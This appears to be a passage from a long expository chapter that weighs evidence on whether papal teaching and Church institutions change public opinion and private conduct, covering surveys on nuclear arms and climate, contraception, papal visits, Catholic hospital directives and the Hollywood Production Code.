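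## Does papal teaching change opinion and private conduct?

The Church's restrictions on embryo research and fertility treatment seldom lasted where most people disagreed with them. Popes and bishops could avoid this if their teaching changed public opinion. Researchers have tested whether it does by polling Americans before and after two major documents, and by counting births and abortions around papal visits. Most of the shifts were small or short-lived, and some of the larger ones rest on weak comparisons.

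### American Catholics and the arms race

Observant American Catholics seemed unlikely to welcome *The Challenge of Peace*, the bishops' 1983 letter against the arms race. Earlier surveys had mostly found that more devout Catholics were more nationalistic. Catholicism was the country's largest denomination, yet Catholics made up only about 1 percent of American conscientious objectors in the two world wars.

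The political scientist Kenneth Wald looked for a change in opinion in the General Social Survey, which interviews a new national sample in most years. One question asks whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on "the military, armaments and defense". Interviews took place early in the year, so the 1983 survey came just before the bishops voted in May and the 1984 survey almost a year after. In *Religious Elites and Public Opinion*, Wald (1992) reported that Catholic opinion turned sharply against military spending and soon turned back.

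Andrew Greeley, a priest and sociologist, had already made a larger claim from the same survey. He calculated that the letter had raised Catholic opposition to weapons spending by about 20 points.

| Thought the country spent too much on arms (rounded) | Early 1983 | Early 1984 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catholics | about a third | just over half | about +20 points |
| Protestants | about a third | about a third | about 0 |

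With Protestants as the control group, the estimated effect is 20 − 0 = 20 points. That would be extraordinarily large for any document, and there are reasons to think the estimate is too high.

In 1984 the survey's designers split their sample in three to test the question's wording. One group heard the old wording, another heard "national defense", and the third heard "strengthening national defense". Greeley used only the responses to the old wording. The survey had nearly 1,500 respondents that year, so about 490 heard the old wording, and only about 120 of them would have been Catholics. With a sample that small, the 20-point estimate has a margin of error of 10 to 12 points either way.

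Henry Kenski and William Lockwood found that Catholics and Protestants differed only on the old wording. They concluded that the phrasing had produced the gap and that the two groups had much the same views on defense. Wald preferred the old question because it was more specific. He also found that people answered the "national defense" version in the same proportions, so he pooled those two groups and got figures close to Greeley's. Both positions may be partly right. The bishops had attacked weapons, not national defense, so a Catholic they had persuaded could object to spending on "armaments" and still support "strengthening national defense". But neither phrase mentions nuclear weapons, the letter's main subject.

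Wald had better evidence that the letter caused at least part of the shift. Catholic views on domestic spending barely changed in the same period, so Catholics had not simply become more liberal. The shift was also largest among those with the strongest ties to the Church, who had been the most hawkish and were the most likely to hear of the letter.

The change did not last, judging by Gallup polls. In 1985, Catholics were 5 points more likely than Protestants to say that the country spent too much on defense, about the same gap as before the letter.

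Few Catholics had heard much about the letter in church. In the diocese of Richmond, Virginia, only 10 percent of parishioners learned of it from the pulpit. The bishops' conference sent out information but gave parishes no program for discussing it. In a 1989 survey, 28 percent of Catholics said their pastor had spoken about nuclear disarmament, hardly more than among Protestants, while over 70 percent had heard from clergy about abortion, homelessness or sexual behavior. By 1987 fewer than a third of Catholics said they knew of the letter. If awareness was no higher in 1984 and only Catholics who knew of the letter changed their minds, about 60 percent of those who knew of it would have had to switch to produce a 20-point rise (20 ÷ 33). Awareness was probably higher while the letter was in the news, and Wald suggested that some Catholics absorbed its ideas without knowing the source. Even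 so, this calculation is another reason to suspect that the true effect was smaller than Greeley estimated.

Jim Castelli, a journalist who wrote a book about the letter, thought the bishops had mostly said what Catholics already believed. In U.S. Catholic's *Bombs away* (1988), he noted that Catholics had been more dovish than other Americans since 1966, and that 70 to 84 percent supported a nuclear freeze in Gallup polls between 1982 and 1984. He still credited the letter with some influence, because a 1983 University of Notre Dame study found 92 percent support. But that study surveyed people active in their parishes, while Gallup polled anyone who called themselves Catholic, so the higher figure may reflect the sample rather than the letter.

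### Laudato Si' and the climate

Pope Francis published *Laudato Si'*, the first encyclical devoted to the environment, on 18 June 2015. He accepted the scientific consensus that human activity is warming the planet, called for drastic cuts in carbon emissions, and warned that the poor would suffer most. Shortly before its publication, 62 percent of Catholic Democrats in the United States believed that humans were warming the climate, compared with 24 percent of Catholic Republicans. If people interpret teaching through their politics, as the filter view holds, the encyclical should have pushed these groups further apart and somewhat reduced the pope's credibility with conservatives.

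The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed 1,381 adults in the week before the encyclical and another 1,374 in the two weeks after it, with extra Catholics in both samples. *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?* (Li, Hilgard and colleagues, 2016) compared people who had heard of the encyclical with people who had not. Overall, the two groups were about equally concerned about climate change, but having heard of the encyclical was associated with more concern among liberals and less among conservatives. Catholics showed the same pattern. Conservative Catholics who knew of the encyclical also rated the pope as less credible on climate change than those who did not.

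This is what the filter view predicts, but the differences were small, and the comparison is flawed because people with strong opinions on climate change follow the news about it and so were more likely to have heard of the encyclical. Li and colleagues tested this with 602 people whom the center interviewed both before and after publication, of whom 175 learned of the encyclical between the two interviews and 270 never did. Those who learned of it did not become significantly more polarized, and people's concern about climate change after the encyclical closely tracked their concern before it. At least part of the gap between liberals and conservatives who had heard of the encyclical therefore probably existed before June 2015. The fall in the pope's credibility among conservatives also appeared in the panel, though conservative Catholics seemed less willing than other conservatives to lower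 their rating of him.

A second team at the center studied the same 602 people to see whether the encyclical had worked indirectly. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Pope's Encyclical Boosted His Credibility on Climate Change, Especially Among Liberals*, the encyclical had no direct effect on beliefs about how serious climate change is or whom it harms. It did raise the pope's credibility, mainly among liberals, and people who found him more credible were more concerned. The lead researcher, Asheley Landrum, said the pope had "excited his base". But the causal order is uncertain, because people who already worry about the climate have reason to find a pope who agrees with them more credible.

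Yale and George Mason universities got a more encouraging result when they surveyed the same panel of about 1,000 adults in the spring and fall of 2015. Religion News Service's *Pope moves the needle on global warming. A little* reported that the share of Catholics who thought global warming was happening rose from two thirds to three quarters. The share certain of it rose from 31 to 44 percent. Among all Americans, the share who thought it was happening rose from 62 to 66 percent. Catholics are about a fifth of American adults, so the share among non-Catholics must have risen by about 3 points, roughly 5 points less than among Catholics. A panel of this size would include only about 200 Catholics, so chance could explain that gap.

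The political scientists Bryan Schonfeld and Sam Winter-Levy reanalyzed this panel in *Factual or Moral Persuasion in the United States?* (2020), focusing on Catholics who attended church every week, and concluded that the pope's influence remained significant. Their main estimate, 0.27 on a five-point scale of support for more action on climate change, is statistically significant. But it measures the extra change associated with being both Catholic and a weekly churchgoer, after subtracting the changes associated with each separately (−0.11 for Catholics and −0.08 for weekly attenders). Together, the three figures imply that support among weekly churchgoing Catholics rose by only about 0.09 points more than among non-Catholics who did not attend weekly (allowing for rounding). Much of the 0.27 comes from Catholics who attended less often and non-Catholics who attended weekly falling behind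 that comparison group.

Their other results are weaker. Catholics as a whole did not become significantly more certain that the planet was warming. Churchgoing Catholics who had doubted it in the spring did, by the study's looser standard of significance, but the panel included only 181 doubters of any religion, so the result may depend on a dozen or two people. Schonfeld and Winter-Levy also found that changes in support for action followed changes in factual belief more closely than changes in whether people saw warming as a religious issue. If that is right, Francis had more effect by endorsing the science than by calling for an ecological conversion. However, the study did not randomly assign people to change one belief and not the other, so some third influence may have moved both factual belief and support for action.

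They also looked at Europe, using a survey that happened to be under way in Hungary, Israel, Lithuania, Poland and Portugal in June 2015. It asked people to rate, on a six-point scale, how far they saw themselves as someone who cares for nature. Between the 15 days before the encyclical and the 15 days after it, Catholics' answers rose by 0.26 points relative to everyone else's. More than half of that came from a 0.14-point fall among non-Catholics, and Catholics' own answers rose by only about 0.12 points. Over 10 days, the relative estimate is the same size but does not meet even the looser standard.

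Random assignment avoids most of these problems. In an experiment with a national sample of 1,212 American adults, researchers briefly exposed some participants to Pope Francis before asking about climate change. Those participants were more likely to call it a moral issue, particularly clearly among Republicans. Exposed Democrats were more likely to feel personally responsible for causing climate change and for helping to limit it. The effects were stronger among people who already knew of the pope's views, which suggests that the exposure reminded them of something they had heard before. About 44 percent of the sample knew nothing of those views.

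### Why the climate studies disagree

These studies measured the encyclical's effect at different times. The Annenberg interviewers finished within two weeks of publication, when conservative commentators were attacking the encyclical and Catholic politicians such as Jeb Bush and Rick Santorum were questioning whether a pope should take a position on the subject. The fall round of the Yale and George Mason panel followed Francis's popular visit to the United States in September, so the visit may have contributed as much as the encyclical to a rise in October.

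The studies also compared different groups. If the news coverage raised concern among everyone, including people who could not recall the encyclical by name, a comparison of aware and unaware people would miss that rise. A comparison of spring with fall would include it, along with the effects of everything else that happened in those months. The survey questions differed too. People can more easily agree that climate change is a moral issue than change their minds about whether humans cause it, so an experiment with questions about morality is more likely to find a change.

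Few American Catholics heard about the encyclical in church. A July 2015 survey found that 40 percent had heard of it, and 23 percent of those had heard about it at Mass, which is about 9 percent of all American Catholics. Religion News Service reported that by the fall, 18 percent had heard the pope's views on global warming discussed in church at least a little, while 56 percent had encountered them in the media.

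The gains were probably temporary. YouGov found that acceptance of human-caused climate change rose about as much after the encyclical as it had after an American government report on global temperatures that January, and that the earlier rise had soon disappeared. Landrum and a colleague (2022) reviewed the published research and found small, possibly temporary increases in concern and in the pope's credibility, with conservatives responding less favorably. In 2023, eight years after the encyclical, American Catholics were no more likely than other Americans to call climate change a serious problem, according to Pew Research Center figures in The Evangelist. Catholics had also matched the public just before the encyclical, when 71 percent of both groups believed in climate change.

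The filter view holds up fairly well on climate, though less well than the first reports suggested. Average opinion showed little lasting change, and some conservatives thought less of the pope. The gap over climate change widened as predicted when the Annenberg researchers compared different groups of people, but the widening was too weak to confirm when they followed the same people over time.

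### *Humanae Vitae* and the pill

Birth control is a stricter test than any opinion poll, because the Church's rule was specific and demographers had already been asking married women about contraception for years.

In *Humanae Vitae*, issued in July 1968, Paul VI taught that a couple may space births by abstaining on fertile days but may not use any method that makes intercourse infertile. The ban covered the pill, which had been on sale in the United States since 1960. Pius XI had condemned contraception in 1930, but many Catholics had expected the rule to change. Most members of a commission that advised Paul VI had recommended relaxing it, and newspapers had published their report in 1967.

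| Year of national survey | White married Catholic women aged 18 to 39 using methods the Church forbade |
| --- | --- |
| 1955 | 30% |
| 1960 | 38% |
| 1965 | 51% |
| 1970 | 68% |

The share rose by 13 points between 1960 and 1965. At that pace it would have reached 64 percent in 1970, but it reached 68. If the encyclical had persuaded many women to give up contraception, the increase should have slowed, but it sped up. There is only one survey soon after 1968, and the pill was still spreading, so the share might have risen even faster without the encyclical. But any restraining effect was too small to interrupt the trend, even though the pope was writing formally, within his own field, about the private conduct of his own followers.

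Greeley thought the encyclical had harmed the Church. In Gallup polls, the share of American Catholics who said they had been to church in the past week fell from about 65 percent in 1968 to about 55 percent in 1973, while Protestant attendance was roughly level. He argued that Catholics who rejected the teaching on birth control stopped trusting the Church on other matters and went to Mass less often. This would be the loss of standing that the filter view predicts, in a case that had little to do with party politics. But the Second Vatican Council had also changed the Mass and relaxed many old rules during the 1960s, which may have led Catholics to stop thinking of attendance as a strict duty. The council's reforms and the encyclical affected all American Catholics at about the same time, so their effects are very hard to separate.

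### Births and abortions after papal visits

Economists have had more success measuring the effects of papal visits than those of encyclicals, because a pope reaches different places on different dates. They can compare a place he has just visited with the same place earlier or with places he has not yet reached.

John Paul II spent ten days in Brazil in October 1991. Brazil's fertility rate had fallen from 4.4 children per woman in 1980 to 2.9. According to the American Economic Association's *The power of Papal persuasion* (2017), he used the words "marriage" and "children" more than twice as often as on his 1980 trip, and spoke of abortion, contraceptives and sterilization, which he had not mentioned then. By coincidence, interviewers for the Demographic and Health Surveys, an American-funded program that records women's birth histories in developing countries, were working in Brazil from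 September to December.

*Persuasion* (Bassi and Rasul 2017) compared the women whom the program interviewed before, during and after the visit. The share who intended to use contraception fell by more than 40 percent, and unprotected sex became 30 percent more frequent. Later surveys recorded an increase in births nine months after the visit, equal to 1.6 percent of a year's births. But the women did not have more children in total, so some had apparently had a child sooner than they otherwise would have. The figures on intentions show the visit's effect only if the women interviewed after it were otherwise similar to those interviewed before it.

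Papal visits to Italian provinces reduced abortions there by 10 to 20 percent, according to *Papal visits and abortions* (Farina and Pathania, 2019). The study used official monthly counts and covered 129 visits that John Paul II and Benedict XVI made to 85 provinces between 1979 and 2012. The drop began in the third month after a visit and lasted until about the fourteenth. Abortions had not been falling unusually fast before the visits. The drop was larger when the pope spoke about abortion. Church attendance also rose, but births did not change.

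If women had been carrying pregnancies to term that they would otherwise have ended, births should have risen. About 20 of every 100 pregnancies in Italy ended in abortion, leaving 80 births. A 15 percent fall in abortions would therefore mean 3 more births, an increase of about 3.7 percent. Farina and Pathania could rule out any rise above about 1.2 percent. The delay is also evidence against this explanation, because if women who were already pregnant had changed their minds, abortions would have fallen at once. Farina and Pathania concluded that fewer women were becoming pregnant by accident.

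Farina and Pathania explained this with a simple model. A woman who does not want a child chooses how careful to be, *c*. Being careful has a cost, *f(c)*, but lowers her chance of pregnancy, *p(c)*. If she becomes pregnant, she chooses the less costly of an abortion, at cost *a*, and a birth, at cost *b*. She therefore picks the *c* that minimizes *f(c) + p(c) × min(a, b)*. The costs include shame and distress as well as money, and a papal visit raises *a*. This changes nothing for a woman who would have had the baby anyway. Other women become more careful, so they are less likely to become pregnant. If they do, some still choose an abortion, while those for whom abortion is now the more costly option have the baby. Because births stayed level, they inferred that few Italian women were in this last group.

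Being more careful could mean abstaining or using contraception, which the Church forbids. The abortion records don't show which of the two people chose. If contraception accounts for most of the change, the visits led Italians to follow the Church's teaching on abortion by disregarding its teaching on contraception. Some women may also have had secret abortions that the official counts missed, but this is less likely to be the main explanation because the counts did not drop immediately.

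The widest study covers 16 of John Paul II's visits to 13 Latin American and Caribbean countries between 1979 and 1996. Iyer, Lopez de mesa Moyano and Moorthy (2024), in *Religion and Demography*, used the birth histories of 133,011 women to estimate each woman's chance of conceiving in any given month. They found no increase in the month of the visit, but a significant increase in the following years after 15 of the 16 visits. The average increase was 0.43 percentage points, more than a quarter of the usual monthly chance of about 1.5 percent.

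That figure is hard to believe. Birth rates across the region kept falling through these decades, and a rise of that size lasting years should have been visible in national statistics. The estimate comes from comparing the same women before and after a visit, adjusting for age, season, number of children and a steady trend over time. Any other change that did not follow a straight line would count as the pope's effect. When Iyer and colleagues compared regions the pope visited with other regions of the same countries, the difference was 0.04 points, less than a tenth of the first estimate. That comparison is the better test, though it may understate his influence because people in the other regions could watch him on television.

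Iyer and colleagues reported that most of the rise came from first births, but this could be an artifact of their method. Women who were childless when the pope arrived had no earlier births, so their birth rate could only go up afterward, even if the visit had no effect.

They also found that births rose more after visits when the pope spoke more often about marriage. One extra mention per speech went with a rise of 0.72 points a month. The average was 0.24 mentions per speech, so doubling it would add about 0.17 points (0.24 × 0.72), roughly half the figure they give for doubling. Individual visits do not fit the pattern well. The largest increase, 0.88 points, followed a 1983 visit to El Salvador during its civil war, when he gave five speeches without mentioning marriage, premarital sex, abortion or contraception. The smallest significant increase followed his 1996 visit to Nicaragua,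 where he mentioned marriage more often per speech than on almost any other trip. In the countries where the surveys recorded religion, the increase was also larger among non-Catholic women, which is odd if his authority was the cause.

### Why the visits had different effects

Abortion law explains part of the difference between Italy and Latin America. Abortion had been legal in Italy since 1978, and clinics reported it every month, so researchers could detect a drop after a papal visit. Latin American countries banned or severely restricted it, and the surveys there recorded only births.

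The two studies that cover Brazil conflict more sharply, because Iyer and colleagues used the same kind of data as Bassi and Rasul. When they repeated the Brazilian analysis, they estimated that conceptions rose by 24 percent in the month of the visit. Spread over a year, that is 2 percent, close to Bassi and Rasul's 1.6, though the result met only the looser standard of significance. None of the other 15 visits produced a significant immediate rise, and four countries had a significant fall. John Paul II may have been unusually persuasive in Brazil, where he talked about the family at length. But one or two of 16 visits would probably show a rise by chance, and the Brazilian visit may have been one of them.

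The Italian result has the best support of the three. It draws on complete official records and on visits spread over more than thirty years, so one unusual month cannot explain it. The effect lasted about a year and then disappeared.

All of this evidence concerns papal visits rather than encyclicals. A visit draws crowds and local news coverage for days. During John Paul II's 1984 visit to Bari, in southern Italy, the local newspaper ran 57 articles about him in a week, while a national newspaper ran two. When he arrived in Paraguay in 1988, about 500,000 people, an eighth of the country's population, came to hear him. Local clergy had months to prepare, and anyone who went heard the message in a crowd of neighbors. An encyclical has none of these advantages, so the effects of visits are probably an upper limit on how much a pope's words can change private behavior. Even the best-supported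 effect faded after about a year, and that was in Italy, where the pope is always nearby.

### Nuns and the birth rate

Catholic teaching may have affected family size more through the work of nuns than through papal letters. Until the 1960s, many nuns staffed Catholic schools, nurseries and hospitals in Europe for little pay, which made children cheaper to raise. Their numbers fell after the Second Vatican Council, faster in some countries than in others. Birth rates in southern Europe then dropped to about 1.4 children per woman, although fewer women there had jobs than in the north.

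Berman, Iannaccone and Ragusa (2018), in *From Empty Pews to Empty Cradles*, compared 13 European countries between 1960 and 2000. They estimated that, after allowing for the general trend, fertility fell as the number of nuns per head of population fell, by roughly 300 to 400 children per nun. Falling church attendance also predicted falling fertility among Catholics, but not among Protestants. The number of priests, who preach and hear confessions, predicted fertility less well than the number of nuns. One would expect the reverse if doctrine were the main influence, so Berman and colleagues concluded that the cost of raising children mattered more than theology or social norms.

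The estimate is very large, and it may reflect more than the effect of child care. Devout families with many children were also the most likely to have a daughter enter a convent, so a shortage of nuns could be a result of the decline in large families as well as a cause. The comparison with priests reduces this worry but does not remove it, because such families produced priests too. The teaching and the services also depended on each other. Nuns entered convents out of religious conviction, and the link between attendance and births suggests that churchgoing families may have had priority for places in the nuns' schools and nurseries.

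## Rules inside institutions: Catholic hospitals and the American film code

Nuns probably affected family size by running the schools and nurseries that families used, whatever the parents thought of papal letters. The Church still governs hundreds of American hospitals. Surgeons there have to follow its rule against sterilization to keep working, so a bishop does not have to persuade them that the procedure is wrong. In the 1930s, Catholics also got Hollywood, which the Church did not own, to enforce a moral code that a Jesuit had helped write.

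### How the directives bind a hospital's staff

The American bishops approved their first national rules for Catholic hospitals in 1971. They approved the current version, the seventh edition of the USCCB's *Ethical and Religious Directives for Catholic Health Care Services* (2025), on 12 November 2025. The conference writes the text, and each bishop puts it into force in his own diocese. A Catholic hospital must then adopt the directives as policy and teach them to its staff. It must also make compliance a condition of employment and of medical privileges (the permission a doctor needs to treat patients there), for Catholics and non-Catholics alike.

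The directives forbid abortion, contraception, in vitro fertilization, assisted suicide and sterilization. A surgeon may remove a cancerous uterus, because sterility is a side effect of treating the disease, but may not tie a healthy woman's fallopian tubes to prevent pregnancy. Staff may not refer a patient elsewhere for a forbidden procedure. If she finds another doctor on her own, they should help transfer her safely.

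According to *Mission vs. Margin* (Schulte, Staiger and colleagues, 2025), a Catholic system that takes over a hospital usually puts its leaders and staff through a series of trainings. The system also employs a "Director of Mission Integration", who checks that the hospital follows the directives consistently. *Ambiguities in Washington State hospital policies, irrespective of Catholic affiliation* notes that interpretation of the directives still differs by hospital and by local bishop, and that some doctors report ethics committees overruling their judgment.

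The same document requires Catholic hospitals to pay staff justly and to recognize their right to organize, "without prejudice to the common good". Yet speakers at a 2021 event marking the anniversary of *Rerum Novarum* complained of union busting at Catholic institutions. The labor rule has the same standing on paper as the one on sterilization, but it is harder to check, because hospitals record every sterilization, while managers can argue about what the common good allows.

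According to Knoblach's *Changes in the Seventh Edition of the Ethical and Religious Directives* (2025), the main addition in 2025 concerned gender medicine. Catholic hospitals may not provide surgery or hormones meant to give a person the sexual characteristics of the opposite sex, but they must use other means to relieve the suffering of people with gender dysphoria. The National Catholic Bioethics Center welcomed the explicit ban in *Celebrating the New Revision of the ERDs*. The bishops also told hospitals not to help patients end their lives by refusing food and drink. They mention artificial intelligence only in a footnote, where they write that it can never replace the human relationship between patient and professional.

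### How mergers spread the rules

In 1995 a secular hospital in Troy, New York, merged with a Catholic one and agreed to follow the bishops' rules. Rani (2019), in *Worried About Abortion Laws?*, reported that within weeks a local advocate for reproductive rights began to get calls from low-income women. When the Catholic side takes control in a merger, the bishops' current directives require it to run whatever it acquires in full accord with Church teaching and bar it from setting up a separate body to perform the forbidden procedures. The local bishop must approve the deal, or at least state that he does not object.

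The number of Catholic hospitals in the United States grew by 28 percent between 2001 and 2020. By 2016 they had about one in six of the country's acute care beds, and more than 40 percent of those in Alaska, Iowa, South Dakota, Washington and Wisconsin. Washington is historically one of the less religious states, so the hospitals' rules now apply to many people whom Catholic teaching never persuaded. Drake, Jarlenski and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Market Share of US Catholic Hospitals and Associated Geographic Network Access* that 38.7 percent of American women of reproductive age live in counties where Catholic hospitals have a high market share.

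### What changes when a hospital becomes Catholic

Hill, Slusky and Ginther (2017), in *Reproductive Health Care in Catholic-Owned Hospitals*, followed the same hospitals over time, because Catholic and other hospitals may serve different patients and a simple comparison could mislead. They used inpatient records from 1998 to 2013 for 1,002 hospitals in six states, 37 of which became Catholic, stopped being Catholic, or did both.

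| Tubal ligations per hospital bed per year | Before the change | After the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 hospitals that became Catholic | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| 13 hospitals that stopped being Catholic | 0.24 | 0.43 |

After adjusting for fixed differences between hospitals and for national trends, Hill and colleagues estimated that Catholic affiliation reduced the number of tubal ligations, the usual operation to sterilize a woman, by 0.141 per bed each year. That is 31 percent of the average at non-Catholic hospitals, which was 0.456. In a hospital with 250 beds, it means about 35 fewer operations a year out of 114. Caesarean sections, which the Church permits, did not change significantly, so a loss of maternity patients does not explain the reduction.

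A woman whose hospital became Catholic between two births was 50 percent more likely to have the second baby at a non-Catholic hospital. Hill and colleagues thought such switching explained only a minor part of the drop in tubal ligations. They estimated that Catholic ownership meant about 10,000 fewer tubal ligations a year nationally, a rough figure because it extrapolates from 37 hospitals.

Compliance was far from complete. Catholic hospitals in the sample still recorded 0.19 tubal ligations per bed, though some of these operations may have treated a disease, which the directives allow. In earlier interviews, obstetricians said they sometimes ignored hospital rules when they thought a patient was in danger. The rules can remain in force after a Catholic hospital is sold, because some sale contracts require the new owner to keep them.

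Critics have reported cases in which doctors at Catholic hospitals delayed treating a miscarriage until the fetal heartbeat stopped. In 2013 a Michigan woman sued the bishops' conference, saying that a Catholic hospital had turned her away while she was miscarrying at 18 weeks. Federal courts dismissed the suit. Hill and colleagues looked for a general pattern and found no rise in miscarriages with complications, though their margin of error allows for an average increase of up to about 6 percent. This result is fairly good evidence against widespread harm of this kind before 2014, but it does not rule out individual cases.

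Catholic ownership may also add services. Schulte and colleagues compared 76 hospitals that joined Catholic systems between 2009 and 2022, and 631 that joined other systems, with hospitals that stayed independent. Joining a Catholic system raised the chance that a hospital offered chaplaincy by about 10 percentage points and charity care by 4. Neither increase remained statistically significant under a more traditional estimation method.

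Schulte and colleagues also concluded that non-Catholic systems were more likely to close maternity units, but their figures give little support for this. A hospital's chance of having a maternity unit fell by about 3 percentage points after a non-Catholic takeover and about 4 after a Catholic one. Only the non-Catholic drop was statistically significant, because the study included far more non-Catholic takeovers.

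### Conscience and access

The bishops defend the rules by appealing to an "institutional conscience". In their view, a Catholic hospital is a religious ministry as well as a business, so performing acts the Church considers gravely wrong would betray its purpose. They add that patients who use the hospital accept its public commitment to Catholic teaching.

That last step assumes patients know the hospital is Catholic and could have gone elsewhere. Almost all the hospitals that changed ownership in Hill and colleagues' study kept their old names. Nationally, 46 Catholic hospitals had no other hospital within 35 miles or 45 minutes' travel. A woman who is refused sterilization during a Caesarean needs a second operation at another hospital to have it done, with its own risks. WPR, Wisconsin's public radio network, quoted a critic in Milwaukee who said the restrictions fell mainly on poor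 women and increased racial inequality. The Catholic system Ascension replied that it cares for everyone, with special attention to the poor. In Hill and colleagues' data, the drop in sterilizations looked steepest among Hispanic women, but the estimates were too imprecise to establish a difference between groups.

The rules also override the consciences of doctors who think sterilization is good medicine. The bishops would answer that nobody has to work at a Catholic hospital, but that is less convincing where Catholic systems are the main employers. Their better argument is that a merger can keep open a hospital that would otherwise close and offer no services at all. Neither of these studies settles how often mergers do this.

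The Center for American Progress, a liberal advocacy group, wants state attorneys general to review how hospital mergers affect reproductive care. Federal law mostly favors Catholic hospitals. In 1972 a federal judge ordered a Catholic hospital in Billings, Montana, to allow a sterilization. Congress responded in 1973 with a law establishing that accepting federal money does not oblige a hospital to perform abortions or sterilizations against its religious beliefs. The dispute has since moved to assisted suicide. According to *Ministry to ICE detainees, assisted suicide laws* (Scanlon, 2026), the bishops count laws on assisted suicide among their chief concerns about religious liberty.

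### A priest and a publisher write Hollywood's rules

Film studios adopted a moral code partly because the law gave them little protection from censorship. In 1915 the Supreme Court ruled that free speech protections did not cover films, so states and cities could censor them. In 1921 legislators in 37 states introduced nearly a hundred censorship bills. The studios formed a trade association the next year and hired Will Hays, a Presbyterian elder and former postmaster general, to lead it. In 1927 the association listed eleven subjects that films must avoid and about two dozen that they should treat carefully, but it had no way to enforce the list.

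Martin Quigley, a Catholic who published a trade paper for theater owners, wanted something more systematic. In 1929 he and Daniel Lord, a Jesuit priest, drafted a code that gave moral reasons for its rules. Its general principles were that films should not lower viewers' moral standards, should present correct standards of life, and should not ridicule the law or win sympathy for breaking it. A second part applied these principles to crime, sex, religion and other subjects. The studios adopted the code in March 1930 and at first kept the Catholic role quiet.

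For four years the code had little force. Jason Joy, the first official in charge, had a small staff and about 500 films a year to review. He could only argue and plead, and if a studio appealed, producers from other studios decided the case, knowing that they might soon need the same favor. The Depression was also emptying theaters, and sex and violence sold tickets. In 1931 a screenwriter told *The Hollywood Reporter* that the code was "not even a joke any more".

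### The boycott and the seal

In late 1933 the American bishops formed a committee on films, and the following spring they launched the Legion of Decency. Its members pledged to "remain away from all motion pictures except those which do not offend decency". Parishes and Catholic schools handed out the pledge, and volunteers offered it to people in line at theaters. Reason reports that *Variety* expected half of the country's 20 million Catholics to join, though nobody could check how many signed or kept their word. In Philadelphia, Cardinal Dennis Dougherty told Catholics to stay away from all movie theaters.

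The studios gave in quickly, and on 13 June 1934 their association set up the Production Code Administration under Joseph Breen, a Catholic who had worked in public relations. From 1 July, a member company that released a film without Breen's seal of approval risked a fine of $25,000. The fine mattered less than the five biggest studios' agreement not to show films without a seal in their theaters. They owned only about a sixth of American theaters, but these included most of the large first-run houses.

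Breen's staff read a script before filming began and wrote to the studio about what had to change. They then read the revisions and watched the finished film. A producer who objected could appeal only to the company presidents in New York, according to *Investigation of concentration of economic power* (1940), a government study. *Production Code Administration (Hays Office)* reports Hays's estimate that by the late 1930s about 98 percent of the films released in the country had the seal.

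Besides the bishops' campaign, the studios faced pressure from legislators, who were again proposing censorship laws. The 1940 study described the industry's aim as keeping films just clean enough to avoid new laws. *The Production Code and the Hays Office* questions the familiar story in which Breen and the Legion rescue a fallen Hollywood, comparing it to a movie plot. Joy had already negotiated cuts before 1934. But the studios had faced threats of censorship since the early 1920s without accepting a strict reviewer. They accepted one within months of the pledge campaign, which is good evidence that the boycott decided the timing.

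In *Vigilanti Cura*, Pius XI (1936) praised the American campaign, begun more than two years earlier, as a "holy crusade" and noted that the studios' previous promises had had "but slight effect". He recommended the American method to the rest of the Church, asking bishops everywhere to collect a pledge each year and set up national offices to classify films. The encyclical came too late to explain why Hollywood changed, but it helped spread the Legion's approach abroad.

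### Why the code collapsed

The Supreme Court removed the code's two main supports. A 1948 antitrust ruling led to the studios having to sell their theaters, and independent owners could then show whatever made money. In 1952 the court reversed its 1915 decision and gave films First Amendment protection. The 1952 case involved *The Miracle*, an Italian film that New York had banned after Catholic protests, so the protests helped to end the legal threat that had made studios want a code.

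Television took much of the audience in the same years. Americans bought about 90 million movie tickets a week in the late 1940s and about 20 million in the late 1960s. Studios needed to offer something that people could not see at home, and foreign films that had never needed the seal were already offering it. In 1953 United Artists released *The Moon Is Blue*, a comedy about seduction, without a seal and despite the Legion's condemnation, and the film made money. Breen retired the following year.

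The studios also found ways around their own rule. Columbia bought a foreign-film distributor that did not need the seal, and MGM released *Blowup* in 1966 through a company it had created for the purpose. Catholic reviewers had also become more lenient by then. That year the Legion's successor approved *Who's Afraid of Virginia Woolf?* for adults, despite its coarse language. In November 1968 the industry replaced the code with age ratings.

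### What the film code suppressed

The code's drafters rejected an adults-only category as unworkable, so for three decades adults could see little from the big studios that Breen thought unsuitable for children. Films could not show homosexuality openly, nor could they show sexual relationships between black and white people, a ban already in the studios' own 1927 list. Breen's office refused to let Warner Bros. make a film about Nazi concentration camps, citing the rule against showing another country's institutions in a bad light. The husband in Daphne du Maurier's novel *Rebecca* murders his wife, but Alfred Hitchcock had to make her death an accident in his 1940 film because no murderer could go unpunished.

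Some directors thought the limits made them more inventive, and Breen's office often negotiated changes that let a controversial film go ahead. *Casablanca* lost its explicit references to an affair but still implied one. The larger loss cannot be counted, because writers who knew the rules never proposed many of the films Breen would have rejected.

### What made each set of rules hold

| | Catholic hospitals | Film code |
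| --- | --- | --- |
| Ownership | The Church or Catholic systems | The studios |
| Money | Doctors can lose jobs or privileges; hospitals seeking a Catholic buyer must accept the rules | Lost ticket sales and a $25,000 fine |
| Checkpoint | None for the whole system; staff apply the rules case by case | One office, before release |
| Enforcer inside | Mission directors and ethics committees, under the bishop | Breen's staff, paid by the industry |
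| Government's role | Federal law protects refusal | The threat of censorship, until the 1950s |
| Compliance | Sterilizations fell by about a third after a change to Catholic ownership | About 98 percent of films had the seal |
| How long it lasted | Since 1971 | Strict from 1934, weak from the mid-1950s, gone by 1968 |

The two compliance figures measure different things, since a film could receive a seal after a compromise and a sterilization in a Catholic hospital could be permissible. Still, the film code seems to have been harder to evade while it lasted, although the Church owned none of the studios. A studio needed one office's approval for each of the few dozen films it made a year, whereas a hospital's rule depends on many doctors, who make decisions in private and sometimes disagree with it.

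Ownership seems to matter more for how long the rules last. Doctors' and patients' opinions have not forced Catholic hospitals to drop the directives, because neither group chooses the bishop. The studios kept the code only while it protected their business. Breen was still in charge, with the same convictions, when producers began to release films without his approval. This fits the ratification view's prediction that rules hold in an outside body only if they suit it. The code's history also partly supports the formation view, because Lord and Breen, both Catholics, gave the code much of its content and strictness. The studios would probably have adopted some code without them, since they already had the 1927 list.

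## What the Church has asked of AI and what has followed

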